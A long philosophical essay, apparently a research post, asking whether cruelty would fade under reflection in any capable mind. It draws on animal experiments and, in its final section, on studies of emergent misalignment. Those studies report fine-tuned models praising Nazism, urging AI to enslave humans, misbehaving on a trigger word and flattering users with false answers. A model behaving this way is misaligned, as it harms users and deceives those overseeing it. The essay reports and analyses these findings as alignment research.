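Cruelty that begins as a means can also become an end. A ruler who has survived by being ruthless for thirty years may come to value ruthlessness itself, and one commenter thinks this is common. Habryka answers that reflection would work against it, because people get bored and try not to be swayed by accidents of their history. That may be true, but people also come to value good things by accident, and a woman who loves jazz because her brother left his records behind doesn't love it less when she remembers how it started.

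### The sadist who learns where his pleasure comes from

A subtler reason to expect cruelty to weaken came up in a discussion of John Wentworth and David Lorell's forum post on values and reward. On their view, people don't know their values directly and have to infer them, partly from what feels rewarding. A sadist enjoys hurting people, which is some evidence that he values their pain. Suppose he then learns that his brain is wired to give him pleasure whenever he hurts someone. This explains his pleasure without appealing to his values, so he has less reason to think he values their pain.

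Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass suggests that it has rained, but less so once someone mentions that the sprinkler was on. Suppose the sadist starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that he values others' pain and a separate 20% chance that he has the wiring. Either would be certain to give him pleasure, and nothing else would. The chance of his feeling pleasure is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so after he feels it:

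P(he values pain, given the pleasure) = 0.20 / 0.36 ≈ 0.56

P(he values pain, given the pleasure and the wiring) = 0.20

Learning about the wiring takes him from 56% back to his original 20%, and no lower, because it cancels the evidence that his pleasure provided but isn't evidence that he *doesn't* value the pain. If he has also given up money and sleep to hurt people on days when it brought him no pleasure, he still has that evidence.

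The militia torturer takes little pleasure in the boy's suffering, so explaining that pleasure away may do little to change his values. He believes he wants the boy to suffer because he has thought about it and concluded that the boy deserves it. But he could explain away his nausea. If he learns that people naturally feel sick at the sight of blood, he has less reason to take his nausea as a sign that he cares about the boy.

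The same argument applies to love. A father feels a rush of warmth when he holds his baby daughter, and then reads about the hormones that bond parents to their babies. With the same numbers, his confidence that he values her should fall from 56% to 20%. Hardly anyone thinks that learning about these hormones should have this effect.

One explanation is that the warm feeling is only a small part of his evidence. He gets up for her at night when he would rather sleep, and he would refuse a drug that gave him the feeling while she went hungry. That is a good answer, but it would also apply to a sadist who had gone to comparable trouble to cause someone pain.

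The calculation also treats the wiring and the value as unrelated, but the hormones may be how the father came to love her. Suppose 60% of people with the wiring come to have the value, compared with 10% of people without it. The starting chance that he values her is still 20%, but now the warmth raises it to about 71%, and learning about the wiring lowers it only to 60%. Likewise, if Baumeister and Campbell are right that people can learn to enjoy hurting others, the sadist may have come to want their pain through a pleasure that began as a quirk of his body.

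One participant felt that a hardwired pleasure in hurting people and a wish to make them happy are different *kinds* of value, but had not worked out what the difference was. Explaining away doesn't give a defender a reason to expect reflection to favour kindness, but identifying that difference without assuming that kindness is the better kind would.

### Does the order matter?

The May reply to Habryka describes a thought experiment in which Hitler gains perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If he got the knowledge first, he might discover that the Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, feel embarrassed and give up his antisemitism. If he got the control first, he might worry that learning would change him, and fix his Nazi ideals in place first. He would end up with the same knowledge and powers in both cases, but completely different values.

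Learning facts should not by itself cause this problem. By the rules of probability, someone who learns two facts ends up with the same beliefs whichever fact comes first. Changing one's own values is different, because each change alters the person who decides on the next one.

One commenter objects that Hitler would be mistaken to make his hatred permanent. If he hated the Jews because of what he thought they had done, he would be turning a means into an end, which wouldn't serve anything he already wanted. That seems right about this kind of hatred, but someone who wants suffering for its own sake could lose that goal by keeping an open mind.

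The May reply also compares values to acquired tastes. Most people dislike beer, coffee or blue cheese at first, and some persist until they love it. Someone who never learned to like beer doesn't miss it, and someone who did is glad of it, so both may be content with their tastes however much they think about them. Kindness and cruelty may be like this. Another commenter doubts that such tastes are so stable, and describes taking prescribed opioids that felt wonderful at first but were no longer enjoyable after the commenter had come to see that they weren't really a good thing. Many people who take opioids have a very different experience.

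Yudkowsky thought reflection might not always lead to a single result. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his view that a machine should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, and should keep options open where there are several possible end points. If a man would lose his cruelty on one path of reflection and keep it on another, there may be no single answer to whether his cruelty is reflectively stable.

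A defender could try to specify the right path of reflection. Yudkowsky's own description covers what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, and "were more the people we wished we were". But the torturer who vomits in the yard may wish he had a stronger stomach. A defender could drop this last condition or count only the wish to be kinder, but the second option would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

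### Petersen's route from coherence to ethics

Petersen thinks reasoning tends to move people's values in a particular direction. He begins with a puzzle he credits to Hume about how anyone can learn what to want for its own sake. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, he seems to have learned something. But if he changed his final goal for a reason, the reason seems to be some deeper goal, which must have been his final goal all along. If he changed it for no reason, he didn't learn anything.

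Petersen again appeals to overall coherence. Scrooge presumably always wanted to be happy, but that goal gives him very little guidance on how to live, so he has to make it more specific by looking for the version that fits best with everything else he believes and wants. Coherence can guide this search without being an additional goal.

Petersen points to Thagard and Verbeurgt for a formal version of this idea, which treats coherence as satisfying weighted constraints. Suppose the torturer believes that informers should suffer and that children should be spared. The boy is both an informer and a child, so these principles conflict. Suppose also that removing the conflict earns 4 points. Keeping the principle about informers earns 3, because it fits with the torturer's loyalty to his brother, and keeping the principle about children earns 2, because it fits with how he treats his own son.

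| What he keeps | Score |
|---|---|
| Both principles | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Only "informers should suffer" | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Only "children should be spared" | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The most coherent of these choices is to stop sparing children. If the 3 and the 2 were swapped, it would be to stop punishing informers. The most coherent choice keeps whichever side has more support from the rest of what he thinks, so seeking coherence can make a man crueller as easily as kinder.

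The torturer could also add an exception, so that informers should suffer unless they are children. He would then let the boy go but still torture grown men who inform. This is the kind of filling in that Petersen describes, and it removes the conflict while keeping nearly everything the torturer cares about.

Petersen extends coherence to a machine's designers and everyone connected with them, so he thinks even a bad designer needn't spoil the result. In his example, a mad scientist builds a paperclip machine to take revenge on her first boss, who worked at an office supply store, but her revenge ends up as one consideration among a great many.

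If there is no sharp line between one person's goals and another's, the torturer can't treat the line between himself and the boy as fundamental. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought common sense supported such a line, because someone who gives something up for his own future benefits later, unlike someone who gives it up for a stranger. Parfit tried to weaken this objection by questioning how deep the difference between persons goes, and Petersen thinks that software which can be copied makes Parfit's point vivid. The point is less vivid for two separate people such as the torturer and the boy.

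Even if Petersen is right about persons, considering the boy's goals isn't the same as helping him achieve them. The torturer already pays close attention to what the boy wants, because he needs to know how to make the boy miserable. Gibbard's coherent Caligula would do the same with everyone. Petersen needs people to treat the goals of others as reasons to help them, and coherence alone doesn't require this.

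Pooling everyone's goals means including their desires for revenge. Petersen may well be right that the result would still be kind, since most people want food, safety and company far more than revenge. But that kindness would depend on what people happen to want, and a population with crueler desires could reason just as coherently to a crueler result.

### What happens when cruel people learn more

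Habryka says in the comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that a huge fraction of people caught up in fanatical ideologies give them up or mellow when their social surroundings change, though he offers no figures. If he is right, many fanatics hold their views partly because of the people around them, which gives some support to the idea that cruelty depends on outside pressure. But a man who softens because his new neighbours disapprove is also under pressure, so his change of heart doesn't show what he would think if he considered the facts without it.

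Powerful rulers are free of some of this pressure, and their record is mixed. One commenter on the May reply judged that about half of hereditary rulers with fairly easy lives were pretty good. The others mostly ignored the common people in favour of the nobles around them, which is callous but not cruel. Another commenter, replying to Habryka, points to Stalin and North Korea's Kim dynasty, who became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. These are impressions of a few famous people, and a dictator surrounded by flatterers may be badly informed and still afraid of a coup.

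Chester's noise experiment is more useful here because it changed what participants believed about the victim and little else. The sadistic participants seem to have taken part of their pleasure from learning that someone had suffered.

They had one fact and very little time to think, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to be people who enjoyed such things. Under ideal reflection, they would have every relevant fact and as much time as they needed. Some might soon be ashamed, but others might decide that they had chosen the right victim.

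## Does the argument reach minds built differently from ours?

A sadist reflects on his cruelty with a human brain, which may already contain some pity that reflection can draw on. So even if every cruel person would grow kinder after enough thought, that might be true only of human beings. The argument's fourth step is about any agent, so it needs a reason to expect harm aversion in every rational mind, or some other reason why cruelty would be irrational in minds without it.

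### Why mammals mind hurting each other

Biologists often trace concern for others' distress to parental care. Newborn rats are blind, hairless and dependent on milk, so a mother that doesn't respond to their cries won't raise many young. An animal that responds to its own young can also respond to others in distress, since they make similar sounds and movements. Living in a group gives an animal further reasons not to injure its companions, since they may bite back and it may lose partners it needs for warmth or for spotting hawks.

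If this account is right, harm aversion helped certain animals in certain circumstances, and other clever animals may have evolved without it. Octopuses are good at solving puzzles, but most live alone and don't raise their young after they hatch, and they sometimes eat one another.

The same process also produced motives for doing harm. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that natural selection promotes selfishness, because an animal's ancestors had to compete for food and mates. He thinks this explains why animals in groups fight over rank, and why human history is full of wars, coups and poisonings. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that other males fathered, though the mothers defend them.

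Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values combine the values people share with other mammals, human intelligence, and several thousand years of culture. They count anger and territoriality among the deeply rooted mammalian emotions, along with attachment and love. They also warn against anthropomorphic bias, the assumption that an arbitrary machine would resemble a human being. People usually make this mistake by imagining malevolent machines, but expecting every intelligent machine to feel guilty about hurting people is the same mistake.

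### Rats that spare a neighbour

In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues tested whether rats would avoid hurting another rat. They trained each rat to press either of two levers for a sugar pellet and noted which one it preferred. Then they made the preferred lever also shock the feet of a rat next door for one second. Over the next three days, the 24 rats in the main group used that lever less on average. Nine of them clearly reduced their use of it, by 25% to 80%, while others carried on much as before.

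The researchers scored each rat with a simple formula:

switching index = (B − S) / (B + S)

B is the share of presses that went to the preferred lever before the shocks began, and S is the share afterwards. A rat that went from 80% to 40% would score 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. A rat that ignored the shocks would score 0, and one that gave up the lever completely would score 1.

Witnessing distress wasn't enough to make rats switch levers. In another group, the neighbours received shocks in the same pattern, but at times unrelated to what the first rat pressed. The neighbours were about as distressed, yet none of the eight rats in this group switched. The rats in the main group were apparently learning what their own presses did.

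Like the people in Crockett and colleagues' shock experiment, the rats would give something up to prevent another's pain, but not very much. Three of seven rats still switched to the harmless lever when it gave one pellet and the harmful lever gave two, but none of eleven did when the harmful lever gave three. In a later version of the task, rats chose between food that came with a shock for their neighbour and no food. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review of such research, reports that females delivered more shocks than males in that version, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

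Habit mattered as well. Another 21 rats practised until they had a firm preference for one lever, which took about 480 extra trials on average. As a group, they didn't switch significantly when pressing it began to hurt their neighbours. The policemen in Browning's *Ordinary Men* also found killing easier with practice, though people can get used to harming others in ways that have no parallel in rats.

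The researchers then disabled a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex, which contains cells that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat in pain. They injected 11 rats with muscimol, a drug that quiets nerve cells, and 12 others with salt water. Before the shocks began, the two groups liked the preferred lever about equally. Afterwards, the rats on muscimol kept using it more than the others did.

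The drug didn't seem to make the rats confused or sluggish. They went to collect their food as quickly as the others, and when the researchers later offered three pellets for pressing the less popular lever, the two groups showed no clear difference in how readily they switched. Only 13 rats took that test, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The drug was also active throughout the experiment, so we can't tell whether the region matters for noticing the other rat's pain, for learning from it or for choosing.

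The rats may not have cared about their neighbours at all, even though this looks like harm aversion disappearing while the rest of the animal's mind keeps working. Before the experiment, each rat had received four shocks in the compartment where the neighbour would later sit. Among 14 rats that had never been shocked, only two switched levers, which could have been chance. The neighbour's squeal may simply have frightened the rats that had been shocked. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues say that a selfish motive of this kind would be enough to explain their results, and note that rats also switch levers to avoid loud noises or bright lights.

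They compare this with research on people who help others. Some help to relieve their own distress at seeing suffering, while others help even when they could avoid seeing it. People in the first group might be just as satisfied to leave the room. If the militia torturer's sickness is like the rats' fear, it shows that he finds the boy's screams unpleasant, and he could deal with that by wearing earplugs.

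### Monkeys, and people on medication

Jules Masserman and colleagues had found something similar in rhesus monkeys (*"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, 1964). The monkeys could get food by pulling chains, but one chain also shocked another monkey in plain view. Most avoided that chain even though it meant getting less food, and a few stopped pulling either chain and went hungry for days. Monkeys were more likely to hold back if they knew the victim or had been shocked themselves. Going hungry for days is a much greater sacrifice than giving up a sugar pellet, but a monkey could still refuse because another monkey's convulsions terrify it.

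People can tell researchers what they want, and researchers can change their brain chemistry without surgery. In *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior through Effects on Harm Aversion* (2010), Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. The volunteers then judged imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. On citalopram, they were more likely to call this kind of harm unacceptable.

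In 2015, Crockett and colleagues used the shock task to test two drugs. People on citalopram gave up more money to prevent shocks, both to themselves and to a stranger. People on levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, no longer showed their usual extra concern for the stranger. Zhang and colleagues had found that this extra concern vanished when the painful option only reduced a loss, and they reported that the hormone oxytocin could restore it. Oxytocin also helps mothers and babies bond, which fits the idea that concern for strangers grew out of parental care.

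If the militia's doctor secretly gave the torturer a drug that strengthened his distress, he might leave the boy alone. But he wouldn't have learned anything about the boy, and nobody would have pointed out a mistake in his reasoning.

A defender can fairly reply that all thought depends on brain chemistry, including sound reasoning. Coffee may help a student find an error in a proof, but that doesn't make the error a matter of taste. So these experiments don't show that harm aversion is unreasonable. They matter because people can become more or less averse to harm while their intelligence stays roughly the same, which makes it harder to believe that intelligence brings a fixed amount of harm aversion. The drugs changed people's choices only modestly, though, and didn't make anyone sadistic.

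### Mice that work for a fight

Some male mice will work for the chance to attack another mouse. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2017) describes experiments in which Sam Golden and colleagues trained older males to press a lever for access to a younger male. The mice were strongly motivated to do it, and many relapsed after being kept from fighting for a while or after punishment had suppressed the habit, much as animals trained to take drugs do. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* reports that about 19% of the mice sought fights compulsively, choosing them over food and continuing to seek them despite punishment.

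Mice of the same strain will also press a lever for peaceful company, if the other mouse is a male of their own size behind a mesh, so these mice may only have been lonely. Another group of researchers tested whether mice were after the fight by giving 76 males a choice between a port that brought them a weaker male and a port that did nothing. By the last day of training, 43 had learned to prefer the first port, and these attacked on nearly every trial. They lost interest when a barrier let them meet the other mouse but not attack it, and they tried less often when the other mouse wasn't already used to losing. The mice sought fewer fights when the researchers temporarily shut down a small part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and sought them sooner when the researchers stimulated it.

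NIDA's *featured paper july 2019* (2019) reports that nerve cells in a part of the brain involved in reward also help to control this behaviour. Those cells respond to dopamine, the messenger that levodopa boosts in people. Dopamine is involved in wanting almost anything, so the finding doesn't show that dopamine makes animals cruel.

Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, compared 35 mice that had to press a lever to get an opponent with 31 that were given one without doing so. Both groups attacked about as often and for about as long, but the patterns of activity across their brains differed. This suggests that seeking out a fight differs from being presented with one, even if the two look alike. It is another reason to be careful about inferring motives from behavior.

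A mouse that loves fighting doesn't necessarily have a cruel value, because it may want to bite and win without any idea that the loser is in pain. Researchers also usually select aggressive males for these experiments and leave out the 20% to 30% that won't fight. Still, the mouse experiments suggest that an animal can find attack rewarding in itself, and the rat experiments suggest that an animal can find another's distress unpleasant. Researchers have changed each tendency by interfering with a different part of the brain. If evolution can combine these tendencies in different proportions in mice, rats and humans, there is no obvious reason why every possible mind should find another's distress unpleasant.

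### A Caligula with nothing to suppress

Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula has none of it. Gibbard introduced him in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999). The real emperor, according to Roman historians, adored one of his sisters and hid under the bed when it thundered. Gibbard's version wants only that there should be as much suffering as possible. We can write his values as

U = S

where S is the total amount of suffering in an outcome and U is how highly he ranks it. Since he ranks everything by a single number, his preferences can't go round in a circle. The clerk who took two cigarettes from the torturer would get nothing out of him. He feels no pity, so he doesn't need to drink or look away.

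A machine whose only aim is to prevent suffering, so that U = −S, has to know what hurts people, make plans and notice when they go wrong. Caligula has to do the same. The rules of decision theory apply equally to both because they concern how preferences relate to each other, not what the preferences are for. Anyone who calls Caligula incoherent therefore has to find a fault in him that the machine doesn't share.

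Sharon Street, who invented Hortense, accepts in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that he is possible, but says he would be far stranger than any human tyrant. We can see why by imagining how he would live. He wouldn't bear grudges, since an enemy's pain is worth no more to him than a stranger's. Banquets and flattery would bore him. He might build hospitals and encourage large families, because the dead can't suffer and a bigger population can suffer more. He would also torture himself if that added to the total suffering and didn't get in the way of his work.

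Street thinks the strangeness of a coherent Caligula helps explain why people feel sure that he is making a mistake. When we hear the name, we imagine a man with friends and fears, who might remember being a frightened child, so we assume he could come to see what he was doing. But the coherent Caligula has no such memories that matter to him, and he cares about nothing else that an appeal could draw on.

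On Street's view, what someone has reason to do depends on what he already values, so she has to say that Caligula has reason to torture people. Many find that impossible to believe. Derek Parfit thought that we all have reasons to prevent agony, whatever we want. If he was right, Caligula fails to see the most important reasons there are, which is a serious criticism of him. But the argument claims that he is in conflict with himself, and someone can ignore a good reason without being so. Other people would have strong reasons to stop him whether Street or Parfit is right.

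An imaginary being can refute a claim about every possible agent, but it provides little evidence about actual people. Street's point about strangeness is a reminder of how mixed human tyrants' motives are. A defender who claimed only that cruelty tends to conflict with the rest of a human life could accept that Caligula is coherent without giving up that claim.

If engineers could build a good enough version of the merciful machine, it is hard to see what would stop them from building a good enough Caligula. A value written as U = S leaves out how anyone would measure suffering, and a physical machine can't work out every consequence of what it does. These problems might make someone doubt that Caligula is possible outside a philosophy paper, but the merciful machine faces them too.

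### Feeling another's pain

Pearce's argument would rule Caligula out differently. He thinks a mind that fully understood someone's pain would feel it as its own, and so could not wantonly inflict it. He has compared such a mind to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched, so that slapping a stranger would be a little like slapping themselves.

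Representing a pain, feeling it, and being motivated to relieve it are different. A nurse who reads on a chart that a patient's pain is eight out of ten represents the pain, because she has information about it that she can use. A father who winces when a door closes on his daughter's finger feels something like her pain. Someone who reads about an earthquake and sends money is motivated to relieve the victims' pain, but may not feel anything like it.

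These often occur together in people, but they don't have to. Many doctors have never had a kidney stone but can predict very well how much one will hurt. Feeling pain doesn't always move people to stop it. Some people love the burn of chillies, and patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it. If the rats did share their neighbours' fear, they may have been moved only to protect themselves.

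The militia torturer has to be able to tell agony from boredom, or he wouldn't know whether he was getting what he wanted. He also has to know that the boy hates what is happening, because a prisoner who enjoyed it would spoil his revenge. But he can learn all this from the boy's face and voice, and from having been hurt himself. The sadistic participants in Chester's noise experiment only had to believe that the other person had a migraine. They didn't need to have one themselves. Highly psychopathic prisoners can recognise pain in a picture while responding to it less than other people do.

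Pearce could answer that this is shallow knowledge. A woman who has been blind from birth can learn that tomatoes are red, but she doesn't know what red looks like. Similarly, the torturer may know every fact about the boy's agony except how bad it is. Some evidence supports Pearce, since both the rats and the monkeys were more reluctant to harm another animal if they had felt the shocks themselves.

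Suppose a device lets the torturer feel everything the boy feels. At the first touch of the hot iron, he would want the pain to stop as badly as the boy does. Pearce seems right that he could not go on for fun. But the torturer wants to stop his own pain, and he can do that by switching off the device. The next morning he remembers exactly how the iron felt, and he may choose to use it again for that reason. Men who were whipped as children know how a whip feels, and some of them go on to whip others, though some never hit anyone.

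Pearce could insist that the torturer no longer fully understands the pain once he has switched off the device, since remembering agony is much weaker than feeling it. That may be true, but then few minds ever have full understanding in this sense, and none could sustain it for long. For example, a surgeon who felt all her patients' burns as they do would be unable to treat them.

Pearce's superintelligence grasps every subjective point of view, including the torturer's, so it would feel the torturer's satisfaction as well as the boy's agony. Presumably the agony would matter far more to it, because the worst pains seem to be much stronger than the pleasures of revenge. But then it rejects torture as a utilitarian would, by weighing one experience against another, and not because it has found a contradiction in wanting people to suffer. If the satisfaction were intense enough and the pain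 mild, the same weighing could favor the torturer.

For the argument to work, Pearce has to show why good reasoning requires this kind of understanding. An agent that wants to predict what people will do has to represent their pain, because people in pain behave differently. But it is hard to think of a prediction or plan that would also require the agent to suffer. If a fully rational mind is defined as one that feels everything, such a mind may well be kind, but Caligula would not have to care whether he met that definition.

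### Whether values come with intelligence

Heylighen disputes the idea that intelligence and values can vary freely. He says they evolved together in living things because both helped animals survive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has judged the berry bad and, in effect, predicted that it would be poisonous. Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they reject a bad move before natural selection does so by killing the animal.

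He also thinks an intelligence without values of this kind could not work, because it would never finish thinking. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

ways for it to go, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life has even more possibilities. Researchers in AI call the difficulty of ignoring the ones that don't matter the frame problem. Heylighen argues that values solve it by marking some things as relevant, so that a hungry animal notices fruit and ignores pebbles.

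This is a good argument against an intelligence that wants nothing in particular, or one that calculates everything before consulting its goal, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require either. A mind with an unusual goal can have shortcuts suited to that goal, as a stamp collector notices the corner of an envelope that everyone else throws away. Cruelty can direct attention as well as kindness can. A torturer notices which photograph a prisoner keeps looking at. The mice that wanted to fight learned which port would bring a weak opponent, and changed ports when the researchers swapped them.

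Sarma and Hay also concede that the thesis doesn't let someone pair any goal with any set of skills. A program that sorts family photographs needs to recognise faces and has little use for algebra. Similarly, an effective sadist needs to be good at recognising pain. A cruel goal does therefore limit what a mind can be like, because pursuing it effectively requires certain skills. But the argument works only if wanting others to suffer rules out some skill.

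If values do come with intelligence, it also matters which ones. Heylighen himself says that natural selection made animals selfish and fond of dominance. An intelligence that evolved among rivals, on a planet where no creature ever had to care for its young, might have only those traits. He thinks current language models pick up decent values along with their knowledge, because they learn from what people write for one another. If so, their decency comes from human beings, and an equally capable system that learned from other material could have different values.

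Heylighen's view also undermines the argument's first step. He thinks present AI systems have no drives of their own and can't suffer, because they don't have to keep themselves alive. Whether or not he is right about them, a system like that could harm people without having any distress to suppress. He also denies that evolved minds add their values up into one total. In his view, many selectors are active at once, and conflicts between them are resolved through something like a discussion. If so, some inner conflict is part of how brains like ours make decisions, and a mind without it may have a different design rather than better reasoning.

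He is more hopeful about moral reasoning. Children move from self-interest to following rules, and some adults go on to reason from general principles, so he expects systems that reason better to handle moral questions better too. Dung replies that someone can understand morality without being motivated to act on it. For example, a torturer could get full marks in an ethics exam, explain why each of his answers was correct, and still go on torturing people.

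Some philosophers, called internalists, would deny that the torturer had understood. They think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least a little reluctant to do it. On their view, he has only learned what other people call wrong, like a tourist who knows which gestures are rude in a country whose customs mean nothing to him. But this doesn't help the defender much, because the torturer's answers are still correct and he can still use them to predict who will be outraged and who might inform on him. Even if sincere judgement requires reluctance, a sadist can be intelligent without making sincere judgements.

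A defender would most likely choose cooperation as the skill, since living in groups helped make mammals careful with one another. People avoid working with someone who enjoys hurting his partners, so a cruel agent among equals would often do better to restrain himself. But he could do so without giving up his cruel values, just as a thief can behave well in a shop full of cameras. A mind powerful enough to manage without partners would not need even that restraint.

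## What do language models trained toward harm show?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the first non-biological systems whose apparent values researchers can change by training and then test. Researchers can also question them, which is impossible with Gibbard's imaginary Caligula or with fighting mice. If cruelty were unstable in every capable mind, one would expect a model trained towards cruelty to contradict itself or return to its earlier values.

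### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful assistant. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was paired with an answer containing only code, which had a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

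Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. In some, the model claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. This spread from a narrow harmful task to broadly harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

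The rate rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later model, and was close to zero in weaker models. This is some evidence against the idea that more intelligence brings more kindness, but a stronger model may just be better at picking up what its training examples have in common.

The common factor seems to have been bad intent. When the researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a security class, the broad misalignment did not appear.

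Probably none of these models had a cruel value. They usually still refused when someone openly asked for help with something harmful, whereas an agent that wanted people to suffer would presumably be glad to help. Even GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers about half the time. Models also gave misaligned answers more often when they had to reply in the form of Python code, which resembled their training, but a desire to hurt people wouldn't get stronger because of the format of a reply. In another version, a model misbehaved only if the request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

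The researchers filtered out incoherent answers, but they checked only whether each answer made sense as text, not whether the wishes in one answer fit with those in another. The eight questions also didn't separate cruelty from callousness, because none offered the model the same result without the suffering.

### Why the harm spreads

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that broad misalignment was a much more efficient and stable solution for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the network is enough to fit the training examples, and stable if slightly disturbing the network doesn't spoil it. A model that misbehaves on only one subject has to distinguish that subject from others, much as a shopkeeper who cheats only some customers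 has to keep track of which ones.

Zhang, Weckauff and their colleagues tried to avoid this by varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell as they trained a model on risky financial advice. They hoped to find a version that learned the bad advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found none with a meaningful advantage. They tested only one model and one kind of advice, so better solutions may exist.

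Their other results suggest that malice may not fully explain the misalignment. They also trained models on online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Any further training may weaken some of what a model learned about being helpful and harmless.

Soligo and colleagues compared two ways of being harmful and found that the general one was easier to learn. This doesn't show that wickedness is more stable than decency. For that comparison, we need to know how hard it is to make a harmful model decent again.

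### Turning a harmful model back

Realigning a misaligned model seems to be easy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026; first released by OpenAI in 2025) found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment. According to Betley and colleagues, this worked even when the benign examples came from a different narrow subject. Mixing in good examples from the start also helped, since misalignment emerged only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

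Wang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after the harmful training. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler patterns called features. Several features had become more active. The one with the strongest control over the misbehaviour, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, could be used to predict whether a model would turn out misaligned.

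Thousands of bad examples made the model malicious and a few hundred good ones reversed this, but the difference doesn't show that capable minds naturally settle on decency. The 6,000 bad examples were simply the whole training set, and nobody claims that this was the minimum needed. More importantly, GPT-4o had already had a great deal of training in decency before Betley's team fine-tuned it, so the good examples may have restored what it had learned earlier.

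There is some evidence for this less flattering explanation. Wang and colleagues found stronger misalignment in models without safety training. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from a model that had never been trained as an assistant than from its assistant version, though they warn that the exact rates are unreliable. One answer, for example, was code to display "join my cult" on a web page, which could count as either insecure code or a misaligned answer. If reasoning alone tended to make models decent, it is hard to see why safety training would make so much difference.

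The malice also seems to be available before harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training on four unrelated subjects drew on the same small set of internal patterns, which was present before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

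### Whether the models stand by their answers

Training a model on a few hundred good examples is an outside influence. The argument implies that a cruel mind would find fault with its own cruelty without such influence.

Some misaligned models describe themselves accurately. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models to judge whether they were, for example, good or evil and honest or dishonest, and gave each model a score, with higher scores meaning more misaligned. Ordinary models averaged 0.04, models misaligned through code averaged 0.39, and models misaligned through trivia averaged 0.90. These scores tracked how harmful the models' answers were, and they shifted when the researchers realigned the models. But a model's accurate description of itself doesn't show that it endorses what it describes,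 since a person can admit to having a bad temper without being proud of it.

Other models give harmful answers but describe themselves favourably. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) had models choose whether a description of an aligned system or a misaligned one applied to them. It calls models "coherent-persona" if their choice matched their harmful behaviour and "inverted-persona" if it did not. Training may simply have changed the advice that inverted-persona models give users without changing how they describe themselves, so their resemblance to Himmler, who told his generals that they had remained decent, may be superficial.

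*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest to testing whether consistency removes malice. The researchers created 108 misbehaving models and used seven methods to train them to be more consistent. In one method, the model wrote a draft, reviewed and revised it, and was then trained on the revision. In another, the model answered the same question in several formats, and the researchers kept only the answers that agreed. These two methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs.

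The same training usually made another fault worse, so that result supports the defender less than it seems to. Some of the models habitually flattered users, for example by telling them that their wrong sums were right. Depending on the method, this habit weakened in only 12% to 42% of runs.

A simple case shows how consistency can have opposite effects. Suppose a model answers a question three times and keeps whichever kind of answer is in the majority. If each answer has a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance of a harmful majority is

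3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the harm is roughly halved. If each answer has an 80% chance of being harmful, the same calculation gives 0.896, so the harm becomes more common. Seeking agreement strengthens whatever already prevails, much as the torturer's most coherent set of principles was the one that already had the most support.

Africa and Mani similarly propose that consistency training tends to suppress brittle bad behaviour and can amplify stable bad behaviour. But much of the improvement appeared even when they retrained models on their own answers without selecting any. And an instruction to "improve" a draft already suggests that a better answer exists, probably a more helpful one. So although these models became less malicious, there is little sign that they did so by reasoning.

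### Choosing a character

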